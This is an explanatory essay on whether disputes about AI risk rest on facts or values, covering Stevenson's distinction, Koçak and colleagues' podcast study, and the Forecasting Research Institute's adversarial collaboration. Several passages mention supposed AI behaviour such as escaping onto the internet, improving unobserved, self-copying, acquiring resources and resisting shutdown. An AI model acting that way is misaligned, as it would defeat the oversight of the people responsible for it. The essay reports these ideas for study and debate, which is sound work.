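# Values and facts in disagreements about artificial intelligence

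## What people disagree about, and how a dispute over values differs from one over facts

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, where people should use it and how fast companies should develop it. Some of these disagreements are over facts, with each side holding different beliefs about what is true now, what will happen or what causes what. Others are over values, such as what is good, bad, right or wrong, or how much each outcome matters. Most arguments involve both, and the mix affects how they can be resolved. Research can, at least in principle, settle a question of fact, but people who want different things have to persuade each other, bargain or agree on rules they can all tolerate.

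Catastrophic risk is one of three disputes that tend to get lumped together as "the AI debate". Experts argue above all about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is almost certain to cause such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, even if the risk of disaster is high.

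Researchers, critics and developers also argue about priorities. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) describe a camp that sees talk of extinction as a distraction from more immediate problems such as lost jobs and misinformation. A person can hold that view and still think extinction is possible, so the dispute over priorities differs from the one over catastrophe.

The public argues about whether AI should do the work of a cashier, a therapist or a priest, and how strictly governments should control the companies that build it. Someone might welcome automated checkouts and still want a treaty against superintelligence. Evidence about one of these disputes doesn't transfer to the others. For example, knowing why two computer scientists disagree about extinction risk doesn't help explain why a parent objects to an AI nanny.

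### Belief and attitude

In the 1930s and 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a useful version of the fact–value distinction. He separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when one spouse thinks their wedding anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. They disagree in attitude when they want things that cannot both happen. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

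Most public arguments mix disagreements over values with disagreements over facts. When a union demands higher wages and a company resists, the two sides want different things, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company can afford. For Stevenson, the difference in aims makes the dispute an ethical one. The ethical issue would remain if the two sides agreed on every fact but still had different aims, and it would end if they came to want the same thing, even with some of the facts still open. Many philosophers reject his further claim that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, but one can use the distinction without accepting that claim.

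### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast and sorted the beliefs that serve as premises for an opinion into five kinds. The examples below are all from guests on that podcast.

- A current fact is a claim that something is or was the case. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks overstated, points out that throughout history countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs.
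- A forecast is a claim that something will happen. LeCun expects that an AI system trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart.
- A causal belief is a claim that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. The assistant, on LeCun's account, will work like a spam filter and block the manipulation before it reaches the human.
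- A definition fixes what a term covers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence uncontrollable in the long run, treats permanent control of it as a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion.
- An evaluation is a claim that something is good, bad, desirable or undesirable. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman holds that real human interaction is preferable to interaction with an AI.

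Current facts, forecasts and causal beliefs all count as factual here, though some are easier to check than others. Value disagreements are about evaluations. Disagreements over definitions fall between the two. Two people may only be using a word differently, in which case explaining what they mean by it resolves the dispute, or they may disagree about what deserves protection.

A single dispute can involve several kinds of disagreement at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They hold different causal beliefs about whether the gains will spread or go mostly to those at the top, and about whether displaced workers will adapt without government help. They also differ in their evaluations of whether a transition that benefits people on average is good enough, given what it does to those who lose. Koçak and colleagues expect that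 evidence could resolve the causal disagreements, but they think the rest will take negotiation.

### Four people and a slowdown

A simple decision rule shows how the two kinds of disagreement can hide behind the same opinion. Suppose a government proposes to slow AI development. The slowdown would make a catastrophe somewhat less likely, and it would also delay or prevent some of the good that AI would have done. A person who weighs costs and benefits should support it if

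reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit forgone

Put the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units and consider four people.

| | Reduction in chance of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | View of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 percentage points | 50 | 20 | Supports |
| Ben | 1 percentage point | 10 | 20 | Opposes |
| Cara | 1 percentage point | 10 | 5 | Supports |
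| Dev | Irrelevant to him | Irrelevant to him | Irrelevant to him | Supports |

Ann and Ben have a factual disagreement. They care equally about a catastrophe and equally about the benefits, and differ only over how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Given these stakes, a slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by more than 2 percentage points. If Ben came to believe that it would reduce the risk by 3 points, he would support it.

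Cara accepts Ben's probability and expects the same new medicines and cheaper goods from AI. But she cares about them less, so she rates their loss at 5, while he rates it at 20. This is a disagreement about values. If she had chosen 5 because she doubted that the medicines would ever arrive, the disagreement would have been factual. Dev thinks building such machines is wrong regardless of the probabilities or benefits, so he may agree with Ben about all of them and still object.

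Economists have built more serious versions of this calculation, and the same two levers turn up in them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of ending humanity. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since people implicitly value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 each. If δ is 1%, the cost is 6% against a gain of 10%, and the AI should run. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and the right choice is to switch it off immediately. Jones cheerfully admits that these risk figures are made up. But the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes both, and one percentage point is enough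 to reverse the policy. That is Ann against Ben.

If the risk stays at 1%, v rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and an extra year of life more. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1, v rises so slowly that people should stop only once they are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. The technology is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how much great wealth is worth having, which is what Cara and Ben disagree about.

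People's values can also affect how large they judge a loss to be. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have on average about 40 years left to live, and Bostrom supposes they could have 1,400 with the medicine a superintelligence might develop. Launching it at once therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends on a forecast of how many years people would gain and a value judgment about whose interests count. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to one third. If all the generations who might come later also count, extinction becomes the central concern, and Bostrom's work from 2003 showed that on such a view even very long delays could in theory be worth it.

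### Why no number moves Dev

Psychologists use two easily confused terms that help to describe Dev. The first is moral intuition, which Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines as a moral judgment that appears suddenly, with a feeling of liking or disliking, in someone unaware of having searched for or weighed any evidence. Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people who hear it immediately say that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and often end by saying that they can't explain it but just know it was wrong.

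A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder regards as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convenience. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) illustrates the difference with views on legalizing marijuana. One person favours legalization because they enjoy the drug, which is a preference. Another favours it because many states have already done it and it now seems normal, which is a convention. A third sees it as a question of fundamental right and wrong, with an answer as plain as 2 + 2 = 4, and has little patience with anyone who disagrees. To measure moral conviction, researchers ask people how much their position is connected to their "beliefs about fundamental right and wrong" and reflects their "core moral beliefs and convictions". People answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

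"Intuition" describes how a person reaches a judgment, and "conviction" describes how they regard it. Dev may have felt immediate revulsion at the first chatbot he used. He may equally have reached his judgment through ten years of reading theology, in which case he has the conviction without the quick intuition.

Dev is also consequence-insensitive, meaning that his objection would stand whatever the benefits or risks turned out to be. In *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, researchers who studied attitudes to AI call this trait "the hallmark of moral conviction". A review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, likewise describes moral convictions as resistant to cost–benefit analysis. People with moral convictions may well tend to be consequence-insensitive, but the two traits shouldn't be treated as the same thing. Ann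 could believe that gambling with everyone's life is a grave wrong and answer "very much" to both survey questions. She would still drop her support for the slowdown if she learned that it barely reduced the gamble. Dev's position is closer to what *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a German study, describes as moral absolutism, the view that some actions are wrong regardless of their consequences. Even most moral theories that look beyond consequences don't go that far.

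### What a poll misses, and what might catch it

Suppose a pollster asks all four whether they support slowing AI down. Ann, Cara and Dev say yes, and Ben says no. The headline figure is 75% support, which doesn't show that the three supporters each have a different reason. Stevenson made the same point with chess. An onlooker who sees an expert open weakly against a beginner cannot tell whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind.

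The difference shows when something changes. A convincing study finds that the slowdown would reduce the risk by only 1 percentage point, and Ann leaves the coalition. Cara's sister falls ill with a disease that AI might help to cure, so the benefits begin to matter to Cara, and she leaves too. Dev stays, though he may be annoyed that the government isn't proposing a ban. Adding a question about risk to the poll would distinguish Ann from the other two, but not Cara from Dev, since both might answer "1 point".

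One way to tell a dispute over values from one over facts is to ask people to suppose the facts were different. If Cara and Dev imagine benefits ten times as large, her 5 becomes 50 and she switches, but he doesn't. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey that used this method. Simon Friis and James Riley had 2,357 American adults rate occupations drawn from a list of 940, first under today's AI and then under an AI that outperforms human workers at lower cost. An objection that disappears in the second round was about performance, and one that remains appears to be about principle. But respondents don't always accept the supposition. People kept bringing up inbreeding in Haidt's story after he had ruled it out, and someone told to imagine a flawless AI therapist may still privately doubt that it is flawless. The survey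 would then record a factual doubt as an objection of principle.

Researchers can also compare premises by writing out the reasoning on each side, marking each premise by kind, and finding where the two sides contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues distinguish root contradictions from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. For Ann and Ben, the root is a single causal belief about what a slowdown achieves. But a stated reason need not be the real cause of an opinion. Haidt discusses a study which found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. The researchers who ran it took the belief to explain the opposition, but Haidt argues that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well have produced the belief. Similarly, Ann might have disliked AI first and arrived at her 5 points afterwards.

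An experiment gets closer to causes. Researchers give relevant information to a randomly chosen half of a sample and see whether that half's opinions move away from the other half's. Good evidence that the slowdown achieves little should change Ann's opinion but not Cara's or Dev's. A shift is much more informative than the lack of one, because people may simply not believe what they read. In a 1979 experiment that Haidt cites, students with strong views on the death penalty accepted research that suited them and found fault with research that didn't, but this doesn't prove that they were all absolutists.

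Finally, one can wait and see whether people's views change, which works best for forecasts with a date. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, while job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations have so far shown no statistically significant response to the technology's spread. If the layoffs never come and workers stop objecting to AI at work, their objection rested on the forecast. If they keep objecting just as strongly, it probably rested on something else. The method is slow, and it suits the dispute about extinction poorly because nobody would be left to interview after an extinction, and each year without a catastrophe is compatible with either a low risk or a high one that hasn't yet materialized.

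### Words that describe and judge at once

All of these methods depend on being able to separate what a person believes is true from how the person judges it. Ordinary language makes this hard. Philosophers distinguish thin terms, such as "right", "bad" and "ought", which do little more than evaluate, from thick terms, which also describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples of thick terms. Calling someone cruel both roughly describes what they did and condemns it.

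Many words in AI policy, including "harm" and "safe", combine a factual claim with a value judgment. Suppose a company calls its chatbot safe. It may mean that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and that this is good enough. A doctor can accept the figure and still disagree that the chatbot is safe. Similarly, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argues that conversational AI can meaningfully reduce loneliness. As Koçak and colleagues read the two arguments, Huberman disputes whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that anyone set out to measure, but doesn't contest the measured reductions.

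The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded from cases like this that facts and values are so entangled that nobody can draw a sharp line between judgments of value and matters of fact (Faerna, 2008, *Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”*). A blurry line is often enough for practical purposes. If the company and the doctor replace the disputed word with a measurement, agree that the rate of dangerous medical advice is one in 10,000, and still disagree, they are disagreeing about how much risk a patient should have to bear. Values still affect the measurement, because somebody had to decide to count dangerous medical advice rather than, say, how many users stopped calling their friends.

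## The case that experts disagree about forecasts and causes

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. That difference is enough by itself to make them want different policies, just as a much smaller difference was enough for Ann and Ben.

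Supporters of the view that expert disputes over AI risk are mainly factual accept that experts' values may differ, but they have to show that these differences explain little of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from two projects. In one, researchers compared hundreds of recorded arguments by people who had mostly never debated each other. In the other, researchers had 22 people who disagreed spend two months working out why.

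### From a podcast to a list of contradictions

Koçak and colleagues collected arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, where interviews usually last two or three hours and the host presses guests for their reasons. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026, and used large language models to analyze them in five steps.

1. The models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
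2. They broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and labelled every premise as one of the five kinds. If an argument needed a premise that the guest hadn't stated, they supplied it. This gave 1,943 conclusions, most of them resting on four to seven premises.
3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each one as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and asked whether the same person could hold both. If so, the pair didn't count as a disagreement.
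5. In the remaining pairs they looked for premises that contradicted each other, labelled each contradiction by kind, and separated the root contradictions from the derivative ones.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

On extinction, this produced 9,182 pairs, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships, so a guest who is hopeful about AI companions and one who is worried about them are often talking about different things.

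Counting contradictions alone would be misleading, because common kinds of premise will appear in many of them. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each kind's share of the root contradictions with its share of all the premises in the same pairs. The second figure, in brackets below, is the share we would expect if people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
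|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluations | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On extinction, causal beliefs and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots but less than 40% of the premises. Evaluations account for 11.1% of the roots, less than their share of the premises. The guests talk about current facts more than anything else, but they largely agree on them and disagree about where AI is going.

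The arguments behind these figures are about how the technology works. Twelve guests made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue them in ways that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others replied that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved.

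The dispute over jobs depends even more on forecasts, which make up nearly half its roots. Seventeen guests argued that automating routine tasks moves people into better work, as it has before. Pessimists answered that AI can now do the thinking too, so the historical pattern will break. The disagreement between the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee has just two roots. Krugman denied that software was replacing workers on a large scale at the time, while Lee thought it could already do many routine jobs. Unlike Krugman, Lee also expected job losses to be modest for five years and then grow quickly. Employment figures can settle the first question, and much of the second will become clear with time.

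### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The models found seven contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of them roots.

The first root disagreement is about how AI will develop. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with engineers building something as smart as a cat, working out the guardrails it needs, and going on from there. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually rewrite their own code, and come into contact with malicious people. Four of the other contradictions depend on this one. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. They would have much less reason to disagree about the turbojet comparison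 if they agreed about how AI will develop.

The second source of disagreement is the causal question of whether people could use good AI systems against any that go rogue. LeCun thinks they could, because many groups will have powerful AI at the same time. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. The third source is whether the history of countermeasures that LeCun relies on is evidence about a disaster nobody would recover from.

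Koçak and colleagues describe these as three specific, researchable questions. The first is at least partly researchable, since people can watch how suddenly new abilities appear. The third is much harder to research, because humanity survived every past disaster that anyone can study, so we can't learn from the record how we would cope with one severe enough to wipe us out.

LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. One person could easily believe both, as most airline passengers do about flying, so by the test in the fourth step these conclusions arguably shouldn't count as a contradiction. The two men differ partly in how much assurance they would want before building a superintelligence, which depends on values. The 99% and the zero show that they also have an enormous factual disagreement, but their dispute is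 less purely factual than the list of roots suggests.

### The partial exception

Values matter more in arguments about whether AI companions are good or bad for human relationships. Evaluations make up 33.4% of all contradictions in these arguments, counting both roots and derivatives, compared with 25.6% of the premises. Definitions are also more common than expected. Guests disagree about what a good human connection is and whether an artificial connection can count as one.

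This result is fragile, since it rests on 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The 95% confidence intervals run from −4.8 to +20.6 percentage points for the excess of evaluations and from −1.6 to +11.3 for the excess of definitions. Both include zero, so neither excess is statistically significant. Causal beliefs are still the largest category. The difference in forecasts is firmer. Forecasts exceed their expected share of roots by 15 points on extinction and 29 points on jobs, but not on relationships.

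But the labels may hide some of the values. Several pessimists argue that AI can't offer a genuine relationship because it lacks consciousness or doesn't share our mortality. The models classed this as a causal story, but it depends on what "genuine" means. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls machines that capture human intimacy "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction", and the models labelled that premise a current fact, though it condemns the machines at least as much as it describes them. If the models often made such choices, they undercounted disagreements over values, especially in the debate where values seem to matter most.

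### What the podcast study could miss

The guests are a selected group. Koçak and colleagues call them "expert and expert-adjacent", and they include investors and company founders as well as AI researchers. If Fridman rarely invites people like Dev, who object to AI on principle, the transcripts will contain few such objections however common they are elsewhere. The fourth step also excludes differences of emphasis. The study therefore reveals little about disagreements over which risks deserve attention first or whether anyone should build superintelligence, where values may matter more.

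People tend not to state values that seem obvious to them. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, the highest proportion for any kind of premise. A method that works from transcripts could wrongly count that silence as agreement.

Koçak and colleagues have two replies. First, the models fill in missing premises, so unstated values can still produce a contradiction. This happened with Sam Altman and Ray Dalio. Dalio never explicitly said that a change that harms many people calls for emergency action even if it benefits the average person. The models inferred this premise, and it became one side of a root disagreement.

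This answer is reasonable but partial. The models supply what an argument needs to be coherent, and many arguments are coherent without the value that motivates them. Someone who cares nothing for future generations could make LeCun's case word for word, and nothing in it would prompt a model to write down that indifference.

Their second reply is that a separate project, which gave experts months to state their unspoken values, also traced the experts' disagreements to causes and forecasts. That project, the adversarial collaboration described below, is weaker support than it first appears.

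Language models did the coding. To check it, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from thirty summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' version. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. An earlier version did worse, and one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of its 109 chains. But models had also written the summaries, and this check didn't cover the later steps, where the models found and labelled the contradictions.

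For those steps, the main evidence of reliability is how often the models agreed. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the contradictions on extinction, and when they found the same one, they agreed on its kind 85% of the time. Random errors of that size wouldn't overturn a result of 40.1% against 11.1%. A shared tendency to label loaded descriptions as facts could narrow the gap, but it would have to be very common to reverse it.

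### Two months of arguing

The second project grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

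In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, and a journal version, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

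This time, lack of effort could not explain the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

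The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

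Koçak and colleagues treat this as confirmation that moral values don't drive the dispute. But Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for a probability, and two people could disagree completely about the worth of future generations, or about how much risk is tolerable, and still give the same number. Values can affect that number only indirectly, by distorting what people believe. So we can't learn from the project how much of the experts' disagreement over policy is factual. It is much better evidence about what the factual disagreement consists of and how hard it is to shift.

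Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also expected killing all humans to remain difficult, dangerous goals to be less common in AI systems, and society to respond better to warning signs.

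The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would at some point in that period cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy. These outcomes are so different that two people could reach similar totals while worrying about different things. Even so, the similarity is striking, because the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 160. A large gap before 2100 remains even for a disaster that leaves many more survivors. The median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period were 1% and 32%.

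### Why the near-term cruxes did so little

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests advanced AI, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

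Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, because

10% × 1% = 0.1%

and this already uses up the whole of the original estimate. The median sceptic said that a positive finding on the METR question would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one. Sceptics can change their minds a lot. They just can't expect to.

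The concerned group have more room to move, but their individual questions didn't do much either. Consider someone who starts at 25% and has a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average is

(20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%) = 25%

For at least half the concerned group, the question most informative to them provided at least about 5% as much information, by the researchers' measure, as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

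The two groups also cared about different evidence. The alignment problem is how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about this problem would agree on a solution that should work in principle. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2%. The sceptics' median wouldn't change, which makes sense if they never expected misaligned AI to kill everyone this century. The sceptics wanted to know about progress in lethal technologies, or whether an AI had interfered in an election.

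Even when both sides care about the same event, they may picture it differently. If they are told that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic may imagine a glitch that technically meets the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this as one reason their cruxes explained so little of the disagreement, and they admit that better cruxes may exist.

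### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the questions from 2023 won't resolve until 2030, but some from the earlier tournament already have. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

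The worried experts clearly did better than the superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. As individuals, neither group did better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. Most importantly, the people who made better short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the rest. So far, accuracy over three years is little help in deciding whether the worried experts are right about 2100 or whether the superforecasters should raise their estimates of catastrophe.

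One of the 2023 questions, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, already looks out of date. The median sceptic thought this 20% likely and the median concerned participant 10%, but by late 2026 AI had solved famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Participants had said in advance that such a success would barely affect their forecasts in the wider dispute. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

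### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

A simpler explanation is that many experts haven't heard the case for worrying. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew various ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Most arguments that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it rely on this hypothesis. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned.

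Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one in which AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and another in which it is an agent that may come to resist control. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. People who thought we should never build AI that outdoes the best scientists averaged 1.8, and those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4. This fits the factual explanation, since people who think the off switch will work have less reason to wait. But the same pattern would appear if people who want the technology soon persuade themselves that the switch will work.

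The link between knowledge and concern is similarly ambiguous. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. The 2023 collaboration is a rough test of the first explanation. Its sceptics spent weeks on these arguments and could explain why instrumental convergence might be a reason for concern, but their median estimate still ended at 0.12%. They were not typical, since the organizers had chosen them partly for their low estimates and most weren't AI researchers. Even so, if safety advocates begin by explaining their basic concepts, as Field recommends, sceptics may become better informed without becoming more concerned.

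Field's sample is also small and probably skewed. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers, who made up 9% of respondents, came from a single fellowship programme. Still, the answers suggest that the camps are less separate than they appear in public arguments. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

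### When more evidence doesn't help

The 2023 participants had plenty of evidence and patient discussion, but they hardly changed their forecasts. This is the most serious difficulty for the factual explanation, because one might expect evidence and discussion to bring experts together if they disagree about facts. It suggests that something deeper is producing the different forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that differences in worldview explain part of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread and resourceful species unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

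The same split appears in the podcast study. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about extinction because they offer no testable hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes, step by step, how an AI could find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. Koçak and colleagues' models classified the two roots of this disagreement under current facts and causal beliefs. But the researchers observe that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim counts as evidence. An experiment can't easily settle that disagreement, even though it isn't a moral one, because the two men would first have to agree on what the experiment proved.

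A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the concerned group rely on theory because they have nothing else to work with, rather than because they are especially fond of it. In this reader's view, anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader agreed but thought this should worry the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that safety researchers have a personal stake in the answer, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

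Motives like this would be neither facts nor moral values, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much they matter. They found that each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would revise their forecasts if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would revise theirs if leading alignment researchers became less worried. This may be loyalty, but the researchers think it more likely that people reasonably expect their trusted peers to change their minds only for a good reason. Either way, each group may be more persuaded by news from people it trusts than by the same news from the other side.

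It is also not unusual for opponents to still disagree after collaborating. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% found the question too complicated for a yes or no. Those scholars could run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on the year 2100, so continued disagreement about AI is weak evidence that unstated moral values are the cause.

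The factual explanation therefore holds up well for disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is. But a person's estimate of the risk can be a poor guide to what they think should be done about it. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project didn't think of themselves as unconcerned. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die and a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Bostrom, by contrast, can accept a far higher risk for the sake of people now alive.

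## Value differences among AI researchers, critics and developers

People in the field disagree about how large the risk is, as well as how much risk is too much, who has the right to take it, and whether other problems deserve attention first. They tend to attach a factual claim to each of these last three disagreements, which are about values, and sometimes the factual claim explains most of the dispute.

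### Three camps

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces research on catastrophic risk, usually called AI safety, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from earning its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote that paper. The field also took a moral argument from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and regards preventing extinction as a long-term priority.

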